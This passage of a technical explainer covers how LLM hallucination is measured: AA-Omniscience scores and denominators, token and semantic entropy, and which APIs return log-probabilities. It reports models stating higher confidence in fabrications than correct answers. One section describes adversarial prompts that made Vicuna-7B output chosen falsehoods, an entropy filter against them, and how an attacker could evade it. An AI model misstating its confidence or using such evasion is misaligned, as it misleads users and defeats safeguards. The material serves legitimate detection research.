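Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, still on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. It also changed the judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

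Even so, the best scores are far higher than they were at launch. These are the leaders at the start of November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The index is now called the net score.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

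Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

A later news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), cites the same benchmark but gives a much lower rate for Carbon. The figure to use for Carbon is 11%, as listed on the benchmark's own page. That page lists 4% for Argon, another Google model, so Voss probably attributed Argon's figure to Carbon.

The published scores also allow rough estimates of how many questions the leading models got right and wrong. If Fable 5.1 got 68% right and has a net score of 46, it got 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, must have answered fewer than half of the questions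 correctly, because otherwise its net score would have been in the top three.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose we ask two models 1,000 questions each, and no answer is partly correct. Model A gets 600 right and 320 wrong, and abstains on 80. Model B gets 300 right and 210 wrong, and abstains on 490.

| Measure | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as share of replies that are not correct | 320/400 | 80% | 30% |
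| Wrong, as share of attempts | 320/920 | 35% | 41% |
| Wrong, as share of all questions | 320/1,000 | 32% | 21% |
| Net score | 100 × (600 − 320)/1,000 | 28 | 9 |

B looks better on the first and third measures, and A on the second and fourth. All four describe the same replies.

The differences are just as large with real models. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%. Given their accuracy, Haiku got about 22% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Haiku abstained far more often, but counting only right and wrong answers, it was wrong 58% of the time and GPT-5 56%.

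The share of attempted answers that are hallucinated is the right measure for someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. HalluLens uses this measure for its Wikipedia questions. It doesn't measure how often the model is useful, since a model that answered only one question in a thousand, and got it right, would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

Measuring false answers as a share of all questions is useful to an organisation estimating how many false answers its users will receive. If staff sent 1,000 questions like these each week, model A would give about 320 false answers and model B about 210. This measure favours models that often refuse to answer, so it should be paired with accuracy or a set of control questions.

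A hallucination rate computed as a share of non-correct replies measures a model's tendency to guess. This is useful to developers who want to reduce guessing, or who are building a system that searches the web whenever the model says it doesn't know. But the rate is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, but that doesn't mean 91% of its answers were false. Voss likewise describes Grok 4.2 as hallucinating on roughly 22% of questions in data from AA-Omniscience. If that figure is the benchmark's hallucination rate, the share of all questions on which the model hallucinated must be lower.

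This measure can also get worse when a model improves. If model B learned the answers to 245 of the questions it used to abstain on, it would still give 210 wrong answers, but its non-correct replies would fall from 700 to 455, so its hallucination rate would rise from 30% to 46%. The measure makes most sense for comparing models with similar accuracy.

A net score is best for choosing a model for a particular job, provided that the penalty reflects how much harm a wrong answer would do there. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, A scores 600 − 320k and B scores 300 − 210k. A is ahead until k reaches about 2.7. Beyond that B is ahead, but both scores are negative, so a system that refused everything would do better, and neither model is suitable without some way of filtering its answers. On the estimates for the current leaders, Fable 5.1 is the better choice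 if k is below about 0.5, and Carbon is better otherwise.

In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. With these weights, A would earn 7.0 of the 15 available points and B 6.5, a much smaller gap than the one between their net scores of 28 and 9.

When questions are about invented things, no answer can be correct, so the hallucination rate is the same whether it is a share of all questions or of non-correct replies. PhantomBench's rates are of this kind, so they can't be compared directly with HalluLens's rates, which are shares of attempts, or HalluHard's, which are shares of claims.

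## Entropy of the next token

Researchers can calculate token entropy from a single reply and, unlike a hallucination rate, it doesn't require an answer key. The calculation uses the probabilities that the model computes for each token, but many commercial models no longer provide them. Researchers also have to choose how to combine the entropies of many tokens into one score.

### One position

At position t in a reply, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(v), which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The token entropy at that position is

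Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Mistral Small 3.1 has 131,072 tokens, so its entropy at one position can't exceed ln 131,072, or 11.8 nats.

In the made-up Sotorasib example, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to "C", 0.35 to "D" and 0.05 to everything else. If the remaining 0.05 belongs to a single token, the entropy is 0.82 nats. This value doesn't depend on which token the software then draws.

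Surprisal, unlike entropy, depends on which token the software draws. For a drawn token wₜ, it is −ln pₜ(wₜ), which here is 0.51 nats for "C" and 1.05 nats for "D". Entropy is the average surprisal over many draws from the same distribution.

### Summarising a whole reply

A reply of n tokens has n entropies. These are the usual ways to reduce them to one number:

- **First token:** H₁, the entropy before the model has written anything.
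- **Mean:** (1/n) Σₜ Hₜ.
- **Maximum:** the largest Hₜ in the reply.
- **Sum:** Σₜ Hₜ.
- **Length-normalised log-probability:** (1/n) Σₜ ln pₜ(wₜ), which is the average surprisal with the sign reversed. A value further below zero means more uncertainty.

Suppose a model answers a question in ten tokens. Nine have an entropy of 0.05 nats each, and the token that carries the answer has 1.28. Another reply has the same high-entropy token but 39 others at 0.05.

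| Summary (nats) | 10 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Sum | 1.73 | 3.23 |

The model is equally uncertain about the answer in both replies, but the mean entropy is half as large in the longer one. A filter that flagged replies with a mean above 0.1 would catch the first and miss the second. A model that writes longer replies can therefore look more certain than one that writes shorter replies, even when both are equally uncertain about the answer.

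The sum, by contrast, can be high for a long reply that contains no uncertain word. A reply of 40 tokens with an entropy of 0.05 nats at each position has a sum of 2.0 nats, which is more than the 1.73 nats of the short reply that does contain an uncertain word. The maximum is high when a reply of any length contains an uncertain word, but it depends on a single token, and a longer reply has more chances to contain a high value unrelated to the answer.

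Length-normalised log-probability also depends on which token the software happens to draw. Suppose the uncertain word has the four options from earlier, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each of the other nine tokens has a probability of about 0.99. The average surprisal is 0.10 nats if the software draws the most likely option and 0.24 if it draws the least likely, while the mean entropy is 0.17 in both cases.

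*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) tested the mean entropy on four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. On WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC was only 0.63 to 0.68.

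They then trained a score that combines means and maxima and gives a separate weight to the most likely token, the second most likely and so on. This raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86 on TriviaQA, and to between 0.65 and 0.73 on WebQuestions, which they had not used for training. However, the training requires replies that somebody has already marked right or wrong. The Calibrated Entropy Score, from *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), also combines the mean and the maximum.

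In another test, the same four models answered 50 questions about an 81-page annual report, with and without the relevant pages. Mean entropy distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91. It may therefore help detect failed document searches, although a missing page doesn't guarantee a wrong answer.

### When only the top few probabilities are available

Researchers who run an open model on their own computers can read the probability of every possible next token. Commercial interfaces return probabilities for at most a short list of the most likely tokens. OpenAI's limit was 20 tokens when Moslonka and colleagues wrote their paper.

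To calculate entropy from such a list, Moslonka and colleagues add up −p ln p for the K listed tokens and ignore the rest. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) first rescales the listed probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the full entropy is 1.28 nats. If the interface returns only the top two, the first method, which uses the probabilities as returned, gives 0.73, and the second, which rescales them to sum to 1, gives 0.68. If it returns only one, the second method always gives zero because the single probability is rescaled to 1. The first method gives 0.37, which is also misleading, because a model whose most likely token had a probability of only 0.1 would get 0.23 and look more certain when it is much less certain. Entropies from interfaces that return different numbers of tokens are therefore not comparable.

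Longer lists lose much less. If Q is the total probability of the unlisted tokens, and the software draws only from the S most likely tokens, the missing entropy is at most

Q × ln((S − K)/Q)

This maximum applies when the missing probability is spread evenly. Moslonka and colleagues set S to 50 and examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1. With ten listed tokens, the median Q was below 0.0001, so the missing entropy was at most about 0.001 nats. In their tests with Falcon 3 10B, detection stopped improving at about eight to ten listed tokens.

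A median mostly reflects positions where one continuation is nearly certain, though. If the top ten tokens covered only 80% of the probability, the entropy estimate could be up to 1.06 nats too low. A short list therefore understates entropy most where the next token is least certain.

According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and the open-source program vLLM typically return probabilities for a temperature of 1, even if the software samples tokens at a lower one. This makes the entropy of a low-temperature reply easier to interpret, because the lower temperature hasn't reduced it. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.6 changed the AUROC for Falcon by less than one percentage point.

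### Which commercial models return probabilities

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they had turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models in the guide, always reason, so they return no log-probabilities.

Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, but by August 2026 newer models no longer returned them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that the change was intended for Gemini 3.X models. Developers can call Anthropic's Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface,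 but Anthropic's documentation from September 2025 lists log-probabilities among the settings that Claude's interface ignores.

Even where an API returns token probabilities, they may be incomplete. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers found that some GPT-5 models returned the probability of the chosen token with an empty list of alternatives. That is enough to calculate a length-normalised log-probability but not an entropy. In another thread, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, users reported getting no probabilities for some requests, and one saw this specifically with longer prompts. Leaving such replies out of a study could bias it towards shorter prompts.

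Turning reasoning off to obtain probabilities also changes what is measured. GPT-6.1 Terra may abstain when it should after some reasoning but guess without it, so its entropy in one mode is weak evidence about its answers in the other. Access to the final answer's probabilities would not fully solve this, because a reasoning model could switch between three birthdays in its reasoning, choose one, and then copy it into the answer with a probability near 1.

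### Substitutes for missing probabilities

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two substitutes to use with closed models. One is to request many replies and count how often each next token appears. This works well enough for the first token. After that, the replies differ, so a count of tenth tokens, for example, would mix continuations of different sentences. An entropy estimated from twenty replies also can't exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats, however uncertain the model is.

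The other substitute is to pass the finished reply to an open model and calculate that model's entropy at each position. This takes little compute, but it measures the open model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the reply.

Suppose a closed model gives a minor scientist's birthday correctly with 99% probability. An open model that was not trained on the date might spread its probability evenly over 365 days, for an entropy of 5.9 nats, and the correct answer would look like a guess. A wrong answer can also look certain. If the closed model splits its probability between a popular myth and the truth, and the open model has learned only the myth, the open model's entropy will be low when the closed model repeats the myth.

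Scoring replies with a second model may still give a rough indication of how obscure a subject is, but it is a poor way to compare closed models. If Llama scores replies from both GPT and Gemini, the model whose style is easier for Llama to predict will tend to get the lower entropy.

### Refusing prompts by their first token

An early experiment used the entropy of the first token as a defence. Yao and colleagues had built prompts that made Vicuna-7B produce chosen falsehoods, some by editing real questions and some from random tokens. Vicuna usually gave one token a high probability at the start of its reply to an ordinary question, but these prompts spread the probability over several tokens. The researchers therefore set the system to refuse any prompt whose first-token entropy exceeded a threshold.

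With an entropy threshold of 1.6, the defense refused none of the ordinary prompts, 46% of the meaningless ones and 62% of the lightly edited ones. If the entropy is in nats, 1.6 corresponds to about five equally likely first tokens. Raising the threshold let more of the attacks through, and lowering it made the defense begin to refuse ordinary questions.

The percentages match 12 and 16 prompts out of 26, so the test probably used 26 prompts. With so few, the true refusal rate for ordinary questions could be as high as 13%. Yao and colleagues also chose the threshold from the results for these same prompts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

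More than half of the meaningless prompts still got through the filter. An attacker who knew about it could also make the search favor prompts with low first-token entropy. The filter detects strange prompts, so it would probably miss a normally worded question about an invented syndrome.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ran a larger test, for which they wrote 200 well-formed questions and put them to four open models: OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B and Mistral 7B. Half of the questions had known answers. Of these, 80 were about ordinary facts and 20 were about facts that sound implausible, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The other half were unanswerable, with 25 questions each on invented people and papers, invented historical events, fabricated citations, and matters nobody could know, such as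 the future.

Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 over all 800 replies. Response length, the best-known text-only alternative, reached 0.63, and no feature of the text exceeded 0.70. Mason and Anand had only the top five probabilities at each position for five larger or newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and the AUROC for these models ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

According to the paper's description of its method, the AUROC measures how well entropy separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, rather than wrong replies from right ones, as is usual. The difference is large here because the models often abstained correctly. Their overall accuracy was 75.8%, so about 194 of the 800 replies were wrong. Even if all of those errors were on unanswerable questions, the models handled at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable cases correctly. A score that flagged all 400 as errors would therefore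 raise at least 206 false alarms.

A second part of the experiment comes closer to testing for errors. Mason and Anand ranked the replies by entropy, checked only the most suspicious ones, and replaced any fabrication they found with an abstention. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent. For citation questions, the last column uses a search for the cited source instead of entropy.

| Share of replies checked | Ranked by length | Ranked by entropy | Entropy plus citation search |
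|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 82.8 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| 30% | 87.6 | 90.2 | 91.8 |

Checking 30% of the replies means reading 240. Selecting them by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, or about 115 corrected errors, compared with 94 for selection by length and an expected 58 for random selection. Entropy is useful for deciding what to check first, but about 80 errors remained among the unchecked replies. Its lead over length is modest, and Mason and Anand had balanced the lengths of right and wrong replies within each category, which removes some of the advantage length might have elsewhere.

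The models' stated confidence was much less reliable. When asked, the models tended to report more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 of a random score. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, but a user can't safely do this without knowing that the same pattern holds for other models and questions.

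Mason and Anand think this contrast is fundamental. They argue that training can teach a model to sound sure or unsure, whereas entropy is a by-product of the calculation that produces the answer. They leave open whether training that targets entropy directly could make a model fabricate answers with low entropy.

They also give a mathematical argument against relying on text alone. They first imagine a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should almost always give the study's conclusion if the study exists, and almost always abstain if it doesn't. A model whose reply depends only on the wording of the question can't do both, because its probabilities of giving the conclusion and of abstaining would add up to more than 1.

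The arithmetic is correct, but this step gives entropy no advantage over the reply's text. If the model's probabilities are the same whether or not the study exists, so is their entropy. Entropy can help only because a real study may leave traces in the training data, and those traces can also change the text.

### Why citations may reverse the score

Mason and Anand report that, on citation questions, models wrote fabricated citations with lower entropy than real ones. A filter that flags high-entropy text would therefore flag the real references first.

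Their explanation is that a made-up reference only has to look right. A common surname, "et al." and a recent year are easy to predict, while a real reference requires particular details that the model may have learned only partially. This is plausible for the format of a reference, but less so for its content. When the model isn't reproducing a particular reference, many surnames could come next, which should raise the entropy at that position.

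The evidence for the reversal is weak. The paper gives no AUROC for citations, and its question categories include fabricated citations but no comparable set of real ones. It is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect in general. One figure shows higher entropy for invented topics than for known facts, but according to the caption of another, fabricated replies have lower entropy.

Searching for the cited source improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when Mason and Anand checked 30% of replies, but lowered it by 0.6 points when they checked 10%. Looking up references is still useful despite this reversal, because a search can establish that a paper doesn't exist, which no entropy score can do.

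Models trained to say "I don't know" often do so with low entropy, much as when they state a fact confidently. Mason and Anand count this as a weakness, because entropy then no longer separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. For detecting hallucinations, however, low entropy is the right result, since a correct refusal isn't an error and shouldn't be flagged.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

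A model can word the same answer in different ways, which raises the entropy of the next token even when the answer never varies. Suppose that a model, when asked for the capital of France, always names Paris but begins its response with "Paris" 40% of the time, "The" 40% and "It" 20%. The entropy of the first token is then 1.05 nats.

Suppose a model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday always begins "Adam Kalai was born on" and then picks one of three wrong dates with equal probability. Its entropy is zero at the first token and 1.10 nats at the point where it chooses the date, almost the same as for the harmless choice about France. A filter on first-token entropy would be more likely to block the correct answer about France than the invented birthday.

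If every possible reply has one clear meaning, the entropy over whole replies divides exactly into two parts:

H(reply) = H(meaning) + H(wording given the meaning)

Token entropy combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to word it. For the capital of France, all of the entropy comes from wording, while for the birthday it all comes from uncertainty about the answer. Only uncertainty about the answer bears on whether the model knows it.

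Moslonka and colleagues found that their score sometimes flagged uncertainty over style or sentence structure, most often near the start of a reply. Giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer can reduce these false alarms, but a person or another model has to identify those tokens.

A model's uncertainty about a fact can also disappear partway through a reply. Once it has incorrectly written that Sotorasib targets G12D, it may explain the effects of that mutation with very low entropy at every later token. The explanation is wrong because of one earlier sampled token, and a long enough explanation will bring the reply's mean entropy close to zero.

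The token probabilities from a single reply can't reliably distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. They show that the model could have begun with "It" instead of "Paris", but not whether that sentence would have ended with Paris or Lyon. Finding out requires generating other complete replies and comparing their meanings.

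## Entropy over the meanings of repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when researchers ask it the same question several times. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues gave it its current form in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, changing only the random seed.
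2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of France?" to show the effect of grouping answers by meaning. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If its second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94. But there are then two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33.

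Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids, and its answers had high semantic entropy. One answer was that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it inhibits genetic recombination, and a third that it controls the breakdown of fats. Three answers with three different meanings have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

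### Deciding which answers match

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a KRAS mutation", but not the reverse, so these answers belong in different groups.

A second model decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments. The software puts the first answer in its own group, then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group; if it matches no group, it starts a new one. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all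 agree and 45 if they all differ.

The grouping can separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service was launched. Of the three sampled answers they show, two gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in different groups. The entropy of these three answers is 0.64 nats, but it would be 0 if they were grouped together. The method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation, while entropy over the wording would not have flagged it.

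Software can also merge answers that it should keep apart. Farquhar and colleagues found a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames. A mistake like this hides a disagreement and makes the entropy too low.

One experiment used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but it would probably still merge "brain" with "central nervous system", because the brain is part of that system. The looser rule also makes the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a model answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it, and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" contradicts it and starts a new group, and the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues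 acknowledge that order can matter even under the strict rule, although they noticed no problem in practice.

Abstentions need separate treatment. Ten abstentions have zero entropy, as they should, but five abstentions and five different invented answers give 1.50 nats, which doesn't show which kind of reply a user receives. Farquhar and colleagues rarely saw abstentions from the open models they tested, but newer models abstain more often, so a study of them should report abstentions alongside the entropy.

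### Two ways to compute the entropy

Both estimators in the 2024 paper use the formula

SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the estimated probability of group i. They differ in how they estimate it.

The counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers the Sotorasib question ten times.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution (nats) |
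|---|---|---|---|
| G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is 0.90 nats, about the same as for 2.5 equally likely meanings. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, reached when every answer has a different meaning.

The weighted version also uses the probability p(s) that the model gave to each sampled answer s:

P(Cᵢ) = Σ p(s) over the answers in group i / Σ p(s) over all answers

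The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use e raised to the mean log-probability per token instead. If this gives 0.8 for each G12C answer, 0.5 for each G12D answer and 0.2 for the G12V answer, the group totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2. Their shares are 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.67 nats.

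The weighted version can count probability twice, because a likely answer tends to appear more often in the sample and each copy also gets a high weight. Counting each distinct wording only once avoids this.

In practice the two versions perform about equally well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two gave almost the same shares on average, though weighting helped when the sample included a very rare answer. However, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities of whole answers. Counting is the sensible default for commercial models, since many no longer return token probabilities.

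Kuhn and colleagues used a different formula in 2023:

SE ≈ −(1/|C|) Σᵢ ln p(Cᵢ)

where |C| is the number of groups. They call it unbiased, but as written it gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one. For "Paris" at 0.9 and "London" at 0.1 it gives 1.20 nats, when the true entropy is 0.33. An average over samples instead of groups would be right in the long run. Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting by probability gave much better results.

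### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times for the entropy calculation and once at low temperature. GPT-4 compared the low-temperature answer with the reference answer.

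These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the 30 pairings of dataset and model.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, which ignores shared meanings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The researchers asked a model whether its own answer was true by showing it the ten sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, then measuring the probability it gave to "True". This method improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

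Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few errors with them. The errors therefore came largely from missing knowledge, which suits a method designed to detect arbitrary answers. They also left out a set of unanswerable questions written to induce mistakes, saying that such questions don't cause confabulations in practice. So the result of 0.790 applies to questions with real answers and isn't evidence about questions involving invented diseases or false premises.

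The AUROC counts every wrong answer, including confident errors that the method can't detect, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found a smaller advantage with OPT, an older open model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over wordings. Those answers were usually a few words long, whereas the 2024 experiment asked for full sentences. A sentence can be worded in more ways, so grouping answers by meaning probably matters more when they are longer.

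### Claims in a longer text

A paragraph usually makes several claims, and a model that answers again may make different ones. Entropy over whole paragraphs would then partly measure changes of topic. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each claim separately.

They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. GPT-4 then split the text into 150 claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false. They scored each claim as follows:

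1. GPT-4 writes six questions that the claim might answer, such as "Where was she born?"
2. It answers each question three times, with the biography up to that point in the prompt.
3. The software groups the three answers together with the original claim, using the looser matching rule, and computes the entropy by counting.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

With only four items to group, the entropy for each question can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The 150 claims required 2,700 new answers.

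GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set that question's entropy to the maximum. This makes sense when a model outputs "unknown" about something it has already stated as fact, but it would be a mistake in a test that treats abstention as a good reply.

The method had a higher AUROC than either of two ways of asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true. When the researchers rejected the claims each method rated most uncertain, the remaining claims were also most accurate with this method, until 20% of claims had been rejected. At that point, one of the other methods did slightly better. The test was small, with 45 false claims from one model. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

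### How many answers to sample

Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 answers per question and found no significant gain beyond ten. Farquhar and colleagues also used ten in their main test, but consider about five enough. Five may be enough to rank answers by risk, but a small sample gives an estimate of the entropy that is too low on average.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.69, so the average estimate is only 0.35. The average rises to 0.58 with five samples and 0.64 with ten.

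The problem is worse when many answers are possible, because the sample misses some of them. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) gives a simulated example in which only 141 of 1,000 possible outcomes appeared. Ten answers can miss a meaning even when there are only a few. In a simple model that McCabe and colleagues use, the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 9%, and ten answers will miss it 40% of the time.

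Entropies based on different numbers of sampled answers are therefore not comparable. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of sampled answers so that scores run from 0 to 1, but this rescaling doesn't solve the problem. For the model that splits evenly between two answers, the average score would be 0.50 with two samples and 0.28 with ten.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and McCabe and colleagues borrow one of their corrections. If f₁ meanings appear exactly once among M answers, the estimated share of the probability that the sample covers is

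C = 1 − f₁/M

In the Sotorasib example, one meaning appears once in ten answers, so C is 0.9. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share pᵢ by C, then divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample:

H = −Σᵢ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)^M)

This raises the estimate from 0.90 nats to 1.06. If all ten answers differ in meaning, C is 0 and the formula can't be used. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with another estimate of the number of meanings, based on entailment scores between the answers.

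They tested their version on five models with up to 12 billion parameters, treating an estimate from 100 answers as the true entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error with ten answers fell from 1.68 with plain counting to 0.80, which reduces the typical error by about 30%. *SENECA* (2026) points out that no unbiased estimator of this kind of entropy exists in general, so no correction can remove the bias in every case.

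The correction also improved the detection of wrong answers. Among eleven methods, the corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while both original versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The estimated number of meanings alone ranked between first and fourth. An entropy that ignores meaning ranked third or fourth, above both original versions of semantic entropy, which is the reverse of the 2024 result. The two studies used different models and questions, and ranks don't show how large the differences were. Still, grouping answers by meaning evidently doesn't improve detection in every setting.

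The number of samples can also vary by question. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start with a probability distribution over the share of answers that have each meaning, and update it after every answer. They stop sampling once the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough. (The inequality in their stopping formula is reversed.) On average, their method needed 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC.

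For a fixed number of meanings K, with cⱼ answers in group j and N answers in total, the basic version of their estimate is

E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σⱼ (cⱼ + α)/(N + Kα) × ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm, and α sets the starting assumption. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.50 nats after one answer and 0.25 after ten identical ones. Plain counting gives zero in both cases, even though one answer can't show whether the model is consistent.

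The full version also uses the probability of each answer. If a model gave its only sampled answer a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so the method can be useful even with a single sample. However, it requires access to those probabilities and a small set of training questions for learning how many meanings are typical.

### Temperature

A higher temperature makes answers more varied, so a second meaning is more likely to appear, but it also produces more nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were meaningless combinations of words, and the accuracy of the equivalence check fell from over 92% to 61%.

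Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. This may be because they tested models trained to follow instructions, which tend to give less varied answers than a raw model such as OPT. Even so, the results at a temperature of 1.5 are a reason not to go far above 1. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gets variety in another way, by steering the sampling towards answers with different meanings.

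The sampling temperature has to be the same for every question and model, because lowering it reduces the entropy without changing the information stored in the model.

### Entailment models, embeddings and context

Instead of testing for entailment, software can convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are close together. McCabe and colleagues compared both approaches with a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each method agreed with the person about whether two answers matched.

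| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 85 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini asked about entailment | 84 | 80 |
| Embeddings, a good distance limit | 82 | 79 |
| Embeddings, the loosest distance limit | 66 | 76 |

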